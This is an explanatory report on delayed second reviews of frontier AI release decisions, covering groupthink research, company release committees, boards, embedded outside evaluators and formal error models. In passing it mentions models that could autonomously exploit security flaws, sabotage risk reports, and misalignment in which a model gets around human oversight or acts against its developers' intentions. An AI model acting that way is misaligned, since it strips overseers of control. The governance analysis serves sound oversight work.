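# Structured delay and second review before releasing frontier AI models

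## What a delayed second review is meant to fix

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before a company releases a model, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough. The release decision is the decision to make a model available to the public, to selected customers or to the company's own staff. The sign-off is the recorded approval, by a named person or body, that the model is safe enough to release.

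Under a delayed second review, a company waits for a period set in advance after its safety reviewers first approve a model. It then examines the decision again, and may reverse it, before releasing the model. The rule is meant to address two familiar weaknesses of group decisions. People may judge badly in a hurry, and they tend to go along with the group or its boss.

### How a model gets from training to launch

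Once training ends, staff run evaluations, sometimes with outside testers, to check for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The company then compares the results with criteria it set in advance. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that frontier companies mostly use capability thresholds for this, meaning levels of ability that trigger some response. If the risk is too high, the company is supposed to add safeguards and assess the model again, repeating this until the risk is acceptable or the company gives up the release.

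Staff write up the test results in a report and send it to company leaders with a recommendation. Some companies have begun to write parts of this report as a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's published framework, under which the testing team reports any result above a threshold to the senior vice-president in charge of the model's development, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Amazon's senior leaders approve the safeguards and read the report on how well they work "as part of a go/no-go decision". At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, according to the company's *Preparedness Framework*. Such a group is a release committee, meaning company staff who examine test results and either advise on the release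 decision or make it. After sign-off, the company launches the model, often with a public safety report.

Staff may have been using a model for some time before its public launch. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this internal use than about how they decide on public releases. A second review that applied only to the public launch would miss the earlier internal use.

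The sign-off still requires judgment. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies apply thresholds in different ways and often leave out a safety margin for weak tests or failing safeguards. Companies also seldom explain how they combine risks as different as cyberattack and manipulation into one verdict. Someone has to weigh all of this and say yes or no, and the circumstances of the meeting can affect the answer.

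### Where the hurry comes from

Time pressure means having, or feeling that one has, less time than the judgement needs. The most obvious source is an announced launch date, because the safety review then has to fit into the days that remain. After OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, a spokesperson said that the launch "didn't cut corners" on safety, while another, unnamed representative acknowledged a compressed timeline for the safety review, according to a report carried by TechYes. Both statements can be true, because a team can run every test on its list and still have almost no time to think about the results. A company can also avoid committing to a launch date, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it declined to give a time frame for the broad version of GPT-6 Astra, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

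Competition also influences release dates. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in late 2025 in response to Google's Gemini 3. That is evidence of alarm about a competitor, but it doesn't show that anyone shortened a safety review. Still, companies' leads are short enough to make shortening one tempting. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that six weeks is a substantial delay in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. A two-week wait would use up about 15 per cent of a three-month lead.

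Test results can also arrive late, or change late. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company first judged that Astra might reach "Critical", its highest level of cybersecurity capability. After several more weeks of evidence and evaluations, the company concluded that Astra did reach it. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The new rating required stronger safeguards before release. If a committee had signed off on the earlier assessment, it would have approved a model whose risk it had underrated. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days late in the first year of its safety policy, according to AI Productivity. A three-day delay hardly matters in a loose schedule, but it could take up most of the time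 for reading the results if the launch is a week away.

### Where the agreement comes from

Conformity here means moving one's stated judgement towards that of the group or its leader. The person may still have doubts in private.

Sunstein and Hastie (2015), in *How to defeat groupthink*, describe a case similar to a release committee's. Ten people must decide whether to launch a product. Most have information that favours launching, but two have information proving that the launch will fail. They write that decades of studies suggest the group will probably go ahead, because groups give too much weight to what most members already know and too little to what only a few know. In a safety review, the few might be the two people who ran the cyber tests and saw something odd, which is the kind of information the meeting is meant to collect.

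A leader's known preference makes this worse. If the chief executive has promised the model to customers and opens the meeting by saying so, everyone who speaks afterwards is either agreeing with the boss or contradicting her. This is why Sunstein and Hastie advise leaders to hold back their own view at the start. A visible majority has a similar effect. Once six people have said yes, a seventh who disagrees has to explain why six colleagues are wrong. Sunstein and Hastie argue that people also keep quiet because they expect speaking up to damage their reputations. At an AI company, a lone objector may be holding up months of colleagues' work and a lot of revenue over a worry that could turn out to be unfounded.

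Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* relays a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing over whether certain unreleased models should ever go to the public. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety. These complaints were made to a journalist, so they don't show whether the same people raise their doubts in the meetings where release is decided.

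### Waiting, looking again, other people and power

The rule combines a structured delay with a second review. The delay is a waiting period, fixed in advance, between a first approval and the release it permits. The second review is a later examination of the same release decision and can change that decision. The rule has four parts, each with a different purpose.

Waiting gives late results time to arrive, and it may also make it easier to object. If nobody can launch for two weeks whatever the committee decides today, a doubt that a tester raises today won't delay the launch, provided someone can settle it within the two weeks. This only works if the company fixes the length of the wait beforehand, because a committee that negotiates the length after approving the release is under the same pressure as before. A company that knows about the wait may also plan around it by setting an earlier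 deadline for the first review, which leaves that review as rushed as before.

In a delayed second review, reviewers re-examine the evidence on a model that has already passed and ask whether the approval still stands. Companies' existing procedures already include some reassessment, but mostly after a model has failed and the company has added safeguards.

Reviewers who did not take part in the first decision have no earlier vote to defend. They might be other staff or members of a review board, which is a body outside the product line that checks the release decision, such as a board committee or an external panel. They add more if they make different mistakes from the first group. Two groups that read the same report by the same testers will probably overlook the same things.

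Finally, a second reviewer needs the power to change the result. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes asking of any AI system in use who checked it, who could have said no, and who owns the outcome. A second reviewer who may only write comments has checked the model but could not have blocked its release.

A pause without a second review only adds time. A second signature on the same day may add a new reviewer, and even a veto, but it leaves no time for new results or reconsideration. The closest current practice to a delayed second review is a 14-day wait that Anthropic announced in November 2026. It covers the use of newly trained models in AI research, not their public release, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

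Staged release differs from a delayed second review because people are already using the model while the company learns about it. The company opens the model or its riskiest functions to a few users first and to more later. A halt to training stops the company from making its next model, whereas a delayed second review only holds back a finished one. Amodei defends slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Someone could accept that view and still favour a delayed second review.

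### Janis and the second-chance meeting

The advice to decide twice is much older than AI companies. In *Groupthink*, an early draft of the theory he introduced in 1972 and revised in 1982, the psychologist Irving Janis tried to explain how able people had made some of the worst decisions in American foreign policy. His main case was the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba that President Kennedy approved in 1961. He also studied the unreadiness at Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He concluded that members of a close-knit group can want to agree so much that they fail to consider the alternatives realistically, which he called groupthink.

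Janis thought the danger in a warm, close group is the closeness itself. Members have less to fear from speaking up, but they adopt the group's norms so thoroughly that they suppress their own doubts without intending to. He listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Four concern the group's view of itself and the outside world: a feeling of invulnerability, shared excuses for ignoring warnings, unquestioned belief in the group's own morality, and crude stereotypes of opponents. The other four describe how doubt disappears: members press anyone who objects, they censor themselves, they take silence for agreement, and some act as "mindguards", shielding the leader from unwelcome information.

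All four appear in his account of the Bay of Pigs. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on Kennedy's staff, objected strongly in a memorandum but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings. Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately. At the most important meeting, he asked each member for a vote but skipped Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about. The president's brother Robert took Schlesinger aside and told him not to push it any further. Secretary of State Dean Rusk failed to pass on the objections of three officials outside the group. The consensus was also partly imaginary, because Kennedy, Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara held very different assumptions about the plan and had never compared them.

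Janis wrote that groups in this condition do not reconsider the course they first preferred when they learn of risks they had missed. The last of his nine remedies addresses this failure with a "second-chance" meeting, held after a preliminary consensus, where each member "expresses as vividly as he can all his residual doubts" and rethinks the whole issue before the final choice. He gives this advice in a single sentence, so readers have to infer the reasoning from his list of symptoms. If everyone is required to voice doubts, the group can no longer mistake silence for agreement, and voicing a doubt becomes part of the task rather than an act of disloyalty. Members who each assumed they were alone in their doubts may also learn that others share them.

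He drew the remedies from two historical successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Almost the same people who had blundered over the Bay of Pigs handled the missile crisis well under different procedures. But Kennedy changed several things at once, so nobody can tell from this comparison what a second meeting contributed by itself. The theory has had a mixed reception. According to EBSCO's *Groupthink*, most critics want to reformulate it and some want to abandon it. Researchers have since tested parts of the advice in experiments.

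Janis's meeting also differs somewhat from the rule that people now propose for AI. It includes a second look, and it has power because the group that meets also makes the decision. But Janis set no waiting time, and the same members attend. He brought in other people through separate remedies: parallel groups under different leaders, outside experts at meetings, and members discussing the group's thinking with trusted colleagues. Hurry plays little part in his explanation. He did emphasise stress, but The Psychologist traces the internal kind in his model to recent failures, a task that seems too hard, or the lack of any morally correct option. So the delay, and the hope that it relieves time pressure, are mostly additions to his idea.

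Janis's own theory gives a reason to doubt that a second meeting of the same people would help, and suggests that involving different people matters more than waiting. If the group suppressed their doubts without noticing, they may have none to report two weeks later. They may even have become more attached to the decision, since Janis also observed that groups invent new justifications each time they recommit to an old policy.

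### Three claims to test

The case for a delayed second review depends on three claims:

1. Hurry and conformity make groups' safety judgements worse.
2. Waiting and looking again repairs the damage.
3. The repair is worth what it costs.

There seems to be no published study of such a rule at an AI company. Evidence for the claims has to come from other settings, such as laboratory groups, hospitals, drug regulators and courts, and anyone who uses it has to argue in each case that it applies to AI companies.

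The claims can fail separately. A hurried committee might approve a dangerous model because the tests missed the danger. Calm reviewers with the same test results would then have approved it too. It is also possible that hurry and conformity do cause harm, but the second review becomes a formality that confirms the first.

The cost is the hardest of the three to estimate. Janis warned that open airing of objections could lead to long and expensive debates when a crisis needs a quick answer, and that outside groups raise the risk of leaks. AI companies say that caution is expensive. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays", and Amodei, quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead". Neither statement gives a figure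 or concerns a second review. A second review can also harm the public. If it looks only at approvals, it can prevent a missed risk, where the company approves a model it should have held, but it can also cause a needless hold, where people go without a model that was safe enough.

*Who Can Say No?* argues that a company may recover some of the money that a delayed second review costs it. The paper says hospitals, banks and ministries adopt AI slowly because they cannot show who checked a system or who could have stopped it, so a company that can show this will sell to them first. It concedes that this happens only if buyers, insurers and owners ask for such evidence. If they don't, the first company to adopt the review bears the cost and recovers none of it.

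## How release committees and review boards differ

OpenAI has published enough about its release procedure for outsiders to trace how a model moves through it. A committee of staff gives advice, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board can intervene. Most other AI companies are vaguer about who makes the final decision. Since autumn 2026 there has also been a new kind of reviewer, the outside evaluator who works inside the company. Any of these people could carry out a second review, but its value would depend on what they saw, when they saw it and whether they could stop the launch.

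### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board

OpenAI's release committee, the Safety Advisory Group, works from two reports under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework. The first contains the results of automated tests that staff run on every covered model before deployment. The group can then conclude that the model has reached a dangerous level of capability, that it hasn't, or that nobody can tell without a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a round of attacks by human experts. If the model has reached a dangerous level, the group also needs the second report, which covers the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, and how well those safeguards held up in testing. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and suggests stronger ones or different conditions of release.

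The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive has picked. Leadership makes the go/no-go decision and may accept a risk that the group would not. It may also decide without hearing from the group, because under the framework the group cannot "filibuster". The group could therefore delay a release for another month of tests only if Leadership agreed.

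Leadership also appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says it wants to mix continuity with fresh perspectives, but a member who objects to a launch knows that the people she is delaying will decide whether she serves again. The chair makes the group's final decision, and the framework does not provide for a vote. OpenAI promises to record the decision and the group's reasoning, but does not promise to record dissent. A chair could therefore pass along a clear recommendation from a divided group, and the chief executive might never hear about the disagreement, much as Kennedy never heard the objections that Rusk kept to himself.

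The group has the power to decide whether a borderline model falls under the framework and to approve the accounts of how a model might cause severe harm. It is also harder to overrule quietly because it puts its reasoning in writing, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, within limits for sensitive material.

Other provisions favor release. The group has to try to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions are fairly strict, but the provision still makes competitors' releases a legitimate topic for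 safety meetings, and discussing them will make it hard for people to forget that they are behind.

OpenAI's review board is its Safety and Security Committee, which is made up of directors. When it became an independent committee, its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The other members were Quora's chief executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, so it first hears about a model from the people who want to launch it. The committee can also demand reports and has regular contact with safety and security staff, but a director has to suspect that something is missing from a briefing before she can ask for it.

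The committee's power to act alone is less clear. In 2024, OpenAI gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. Under the 2025 framework, the committee may review decisions, but "the Board" may reverse them. Neither text specifies whether the committee could stop a launch if the rest of the board disagreed or couldn't meet in time. The committee reviewed the launch criteria and test results for o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, but there seems to be no public case of it delaying a release.

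### Where OpenAI looks twice

OpenAI doesn't require either body to review the same release decision again after a fixed wait. The framework has a fast track for the group to deal with dangers that develop quickly, but no slower process for ordinary launches. OpenAI will reassess its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law, it also decides every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models. Both kinds of reassessment can happen after the public has started using the model.

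OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a closer match, a system of release in stages. Staff first train and test a model in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. Employees then use it for practical work, and finally it goes to customers. OpenAI requires one safety review before employees get the model and another before customers do. The time between the reviews can produce the late evidence that a structured delay is supposed to wait for. For example, if the model misbehaves on employees' computers, the second group of reviewers will know about it.

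But the later review grants a new permission, and nobody has to check whether the earlier approval was right. OpenAI sets no minimum time between the two reviews, and the same people may conduct both. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, while under the 2025 framework the group reviews every covered deployment. The phrase could be loose wording in a blog post, or it could mean that the group now reviews only some of the decisions.

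In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because Astra had come close to the "Critical" level, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The 2025 version required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified good enough safeguards, but left those safeguards to be specified later. OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating on 1 September. A committee in this position has to judge a model while its own company is still setting the standard, which makes it easier for a launch date to influence the standard.

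There is also a dispute about who prepares the advisory group's evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). If the newspaper was right, the advisory group could receive worse reports even if it kept all its formal powers.

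### What other companies promise

The broadest comparison of companies' written rules is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025. Researchers at the organisation SaferAI scored twelve AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They quoted the text behind each of the 780 scores and explained their reasoning, so readers can check them.

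Scores were low, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The median for governance, meaning who decides and who checks them, was 20 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. This gap was wider than in any other part of risk management. The authors suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, whereas some methods of analysing AI risk still have to be invented. If so, companies could set up a proper challenge to release decisions without waiting for better science.

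The study scored twelve companies on two functions that can challenge a company's decisions. The first is a dedicated executive risk officer, a senior person whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75 per cent because its framework documents a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 per cent for mentioning something close to it. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI, described no such role. The second function is internal audit, in which staff outside the safety and product teams check whether the company follows its own procedures. Seven companies scored zero on this measure.

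The study also found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Amazon was more specific about who is told of a dangerous test result, but the first people on its list include the executive in charge of developing the model. That executive is well placed to fix the problem but also has more reason than most to want it to be minor.

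These scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, not how good it is. The criteria are based on an earlier proposal that shares an author with the study, so companies lost marks for departing from SaferAI's own idea of good practice. OpenAI, for example, got no credit for a risk officer, although it has an advisory group, a named decision-maker and a board committee that can intervene. Someone who thinks a board committee is a better check than a risk officer would rank the companies differently.

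The study found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, which is more troubling for anyone who wants to fix a delay in advance. A two-week wait isn't fixed if the company can remove it from its framework shortly before an awkward launch. California law may make this harder, because a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. However, according to the study, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A broken promise to wait 14 days would be easier to prove than a broken promise to pause "as appropriate".

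### Outside evaluators at a desk inside the company

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its risk assessments for some time. In March 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, dated 11 February, and other material. METR published two versions of its review and promised an update if the final public report changed its opinion. This second look would be at the report, and Anthropic had already released the model before the review came out.

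The arrangement became much closer in autumn 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same system access as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report from 15 October. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share them when they matter enough, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

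Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators are supposed to see a model develop during training and follow the decisions about building and deploying it. They can also talk directly to staff, which could help with conformity in a way that reading a report can't. An engineer who keeps quiet in the release meeting might still mention her worry to a METR employee over lunch, and METR can write it down without naming her. CNA reports that the day before the announcement, METR asked AI companies for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about what evaluators couldn't see.

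METR's influence comes from publishing. Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted content. METR has no announced power to hold back a release. The prospect of a damaging report could make executives more careful, provided METR finishes it before the launch or the executives care about embarrassment afterwards.

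CNA describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less information than METR but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest will investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving it more access afterwards. Someone who hears only that "independent evaluators" checked a model would therefore need to ask which tier they were in to know how much access they had.

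Anthropic says the arrangement lets it be accountable without making everything public, since some of the relevant information would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements and says that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on donations and public funds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic will, however, pay Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, is also due to evaluate Anthropic's models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself has said pooled or government funding would be better. Critics of private auditors point to accounting, where firms have an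 interest in pleasing the clients they audit.

Even an unpaid evaluator can drift towards the company's view. Anthropic encourages its staff to treat the METR team as colleagues, which helps with access but risks the closeness that Janis warned about. The team also has few people outside Anthropic to correct it, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One large difference is that bank examiners report to a regulator that can give the bank orders.

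OpenAI has promised outside assessments too, though by mid-October it had not presented a plan for embedding evaluators. Outside organisations will examine its safety cases, its critical safeguards, its models' dangerous capabilities and serious incidents of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that these assessments may run in parallel and last weeks or months. A company that leaves only a few days between the final tests and the launch would have to delay the launch or release the model before the assessors finish.

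In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, welcomes embedded evaluators but warns that they "may not amount to much" if companies give their findings little weight in decisions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists embedded evaluators among five elements he thinks an AI safety law should contain. Until such a law exists, companies can decide which evaluators to admit and how much weight to give their findings.

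### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. It has four layers:

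1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes what it finds.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks the same controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

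The last two layers would give every signatory some kind of outside reviewer and review board. That is a real change for companies whose frameworks had neither. OpenAI already had a board committee, with powers that go further than anything the accord requires. The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) give no one the power to stop or delay a release. A committee that has to "ensure any issues identified are remediated" could argue that this sometimes requires holding a model back. An executive could answer that the company will fix the issue after launch, which the quoted commitments don't rule out.

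The accord also leaves the auditor's level of access undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards. One signatory might therefore give its auditor six months of on-site access while another provides only a summary, and both could claim to have complied.

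### The bodies side by side

The table sets out the bodies whose role in a release is reasonably clear.

| Body | Members, and who chooses them | When it sees the evidence | Role | If it objects | Second look required? | Known use of power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders; the chief executive or a designate appoints them | Before each covered deployment, in detailed reports | Advises | Leadership can overrule or bypass it | No, though OpenAI reviews a model again at each stage | Has no such power |
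| OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive or a designate | With the group's recommendation | Decides | The launch stops | No | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Members of the board | In briefings from leadership on major releases | Oversees | With the full board, it can delay the release | No, but it may review a decision | No public case |
| Amazon's senior leaders | Company executives | In a report on how well the safeguards work | Decide | They can refuse to approve the safeguards | None known | None known |
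| METR's team at Anthropic | Six METR employees; Anthropic chose METR | Continuously, from inside the company | Evaluates | It can publish its objection | None announced | Has no announced power |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | An outside nonprofit; Anthropic chose it | Once Anthropic has written its risk report | Evaluates one chapter | It needs Anthropic's approval to publish | None announced | Has no announced power |
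| External auditor under the accord | An outside organisation that works with the company | No set time | Evaluates the controls | It reports to the board committee | No | No such power in the accord |
| Board committee under the accord | Directors; the company designates the committee | When reports reach it | Oversees | It must see that the company fixes the problem | No | No such power in the accord |

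Members of a release committee have the advantage of knowing the model. If a test result looks odd, they can ask the person who ran the test and read what the model wrote. They have also seen earlier models and know which tests tend to give misleading results. But they share the goal of launching. Their colleagues built the model, their bosses chose them for the committee, and many employees own shares that a successful launch makes more valuable. Such a committee will probably be good at finding technical faults but worse at insisting that those faults are a reason to wait.

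Directors can insist on a delay more easily than release committee members can, because they have less to fear from the chief executive and nobody will ask them to explain a missed deadline to the engineering team. But they do this work part-time and mostly hear summaries, often when the company has already made plans around the launch. A director can tell from a short briefing whether the argument is coherent, but not whether the testers tried hard enough to make the model misbehave. If the testers missed something, the board's approval will only make everyone more confident in the mistake. Distance from the product doesn't solve this problem, whether the reviewers are directors of one company or come from two, as on the joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI.

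The METR team has most of the committee's knowledge and much of the board's independence, but it can't stop a launch. So at present, a company's best-informed reviewers who don't already want a launch have the least power over it.

This affects who should do a second review. Sending the decision back to the same committee is quick and easy, but its members would have the same loyalties and a first decision to defend. A board could use the waiting time to read the full test reports and question the testers without their managers in the room. Evaluators could give the board their findings before the wait ended. Under the accord, evaluators are already expected to report to board committees, so the signatories wouldn't need to create a new body, but they would need to promise that the report arrives before the release and that the committee can act on it.

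### Decisions about internal use

The same documents cover internal deployment in much less detail. Ziosi and colleagues made this point about the whole industry. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, covers an AI agent that only employees use if the agent is a substantial advance on earlier ones. For models with high cyber capability, it requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before large-scale internal use. OpenAI's framework for Californian and European law applies to internal use only "in some cases", and then only to the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

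OpenAI's newer stage system does better, because a model must go through a safety review before staff can use it for practical work. OpenAI also says it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this, since OpenAI's planned assessments include its safety cases for internal use, and METR's employees at Anthropic can observe how a model moves from training to use by staff.

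For now, the public knows the internal rules mostly from the companies that wrote them, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. OpenAI publishes its reasons for releasing major models, but there is no public count of how often its advisory group has recommended against an internal or external release, or how often leadership has gone ahead anyway.

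## What formal models say a second review can and cannot do

There are no public counts of reviewers' mistakes, so nobody can work out how many a second review would catch. A formal model can still show what that number depends on, and some of the results are hard to guess without doing the arithmetic. The example below uses an imaginary company with invented error rates.

### Two approvals in a row

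Organisations can err by accepting bad projects or rejecting good ones. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz argued that how an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how their individual mistakes combine. They compared hierarchies, where a project needs approval at each level, with polyarchies, where any one unit can approve it. A delayed second review is a small hierarchy, because the company releases the model only if it passes both reviews.

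If each review passes a model with probability p, and the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both pass it is p², which is smaller than p for any p between 0 and 1. A second review therefore makes approval less likely for every model, including the safe ones.

Suppose the company considers 100 models, of which 10 are unsafe. One review passes 20 per cent of the unsafe models and 90 per cent of the safe ones, which gives 2 missed risks and 9 needless holds. Adding a second, independent review of the same accuracy and requiring a model to pass both lets through 4 per cent of the unsafe models and 81 per cent of the safe ones, which gives 0.4 missed risks and 17.1 needless holds. The second review therefore prevents 1.6 missed risks and adds 8.1 needless holds. Leaving aside the reviewers' pay, it is worthwhile if a missed risk is more than about five times as bad as a needless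 hold.

A ratio of five is easy to exceed if a missed risk could help someone build a biological weapon and a needless hold costs a month of sales. But the required ratio rises as unsafe models become rarer. If only one model in 100 is unsafe, a missed risk has to be about 56 times as bad as a needless hold, because almost all the models the second review could stop are safe.

The same reviewers have the opposite effect if they review models that failed the first review. If the company sends every rejected model, unchanged, to another group and releases those that group approves, it releases 36 per cent of the unsafe models and 99 per cent of the safe ones, resulting in 3.6 missed risks and 0.9 needless holds. OpenAI moves towards this arrangement by letting its leadership approve a model that the advisory group would have held, though leadership can also refuse a model that the group recommended.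 The effect of a second review therefore depends heavily on whether it can overturn approvals, refusals or both.

### When both reviewers miss the same thing

Two reviewers who read the same test report rarely make unrelated mistakes. Correlated errors are mistakes that two reviewers tend to make on the same cases. Statisticians measure the correlation with a number, ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 when the reviewers' verdicts on models of the same kind are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. The chance that both reviews pass a model is then

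p² + ρp(1 − p).

The same formula follows if the second reviewer reaches the same verdict as the first on a share ρ of models, because the two share evidence and assumptions, and judges the rest independently. The chance of two approvals is then ρp + (1 − ρ)p², which rearranges to the expression above.

At ρ = 0.5, two reviews pass 12 per cent of the unsafe models and 85.5 per cent of the safe ones.

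| Arrangement | Missed risks per 100 models | Needless holds per 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 2 | 9 |
| Both must approve, ρ = 0 | 0.4 | 17.1 |
| Both must approve, ρ = 0.5 | 1.2 | about 13 |
| Both must approve, ρ = 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Either can approve, ρ = 0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

The correlation shrinks the benefit and the harm in the same proportion. At ρ = 0.5, the second review prevents half as many missed risks as an uncorrelated one would and adds half as many needless holds, so the five-to-one bar doesn't change. The review still costs the same to run, so a company whose second reviewers nearly always agree with the first gets very little for the expense.

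This assumes that ρ is the same for safe and unsafe models, but there is no particular reason it should be. The reviewers might overlook the same real dangers because they read the same tests, yet worry about different harmless models. In the worst case, they miss exactly the same unsafe models and hold unrelated sets of safe ones. The second review then raises the number of needless holds to 17.1 without reducing the 2 missed risks.

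Adding reviewers doesn't fix a blind spot they all share. Suppose five reviewers must all approve a release, and on half the models they all make the same judgment. Missed risks fall only to about 1 per 100 models, however many more reviewers the company adds, while needless holds rise to about 23 per 100. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats committee size as something to optimise, weighing the two kinds of error against each other and against the cost of each extra evaluation. For release decisions, a company would probably gain more by giving the second reviewer different evidence, such as tests by another team, than by adding a third reviewer who sees the same evidence.

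### Reviewers who rely on each other

So far p has stayed fixed, which assumes that a reviewer works equally hard whether or not somebody else will check the model, but people don't always behave that way. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this point in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks, and he warned that adding them could make the sites less secure.

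Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three reasons in a computer simulation. The first is "common-mode error", a single fault that disables everything at once. A plane with four engines is less likely to run out of working engines than a plane with two, but more likely to have an engine catch fire, and one fire can bring it down. Similarly, adding guards makes it more likely that one of them is an insider who helps the attackers. The second reason is shirking, where each person does less because others can do the job. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take bigger risks.

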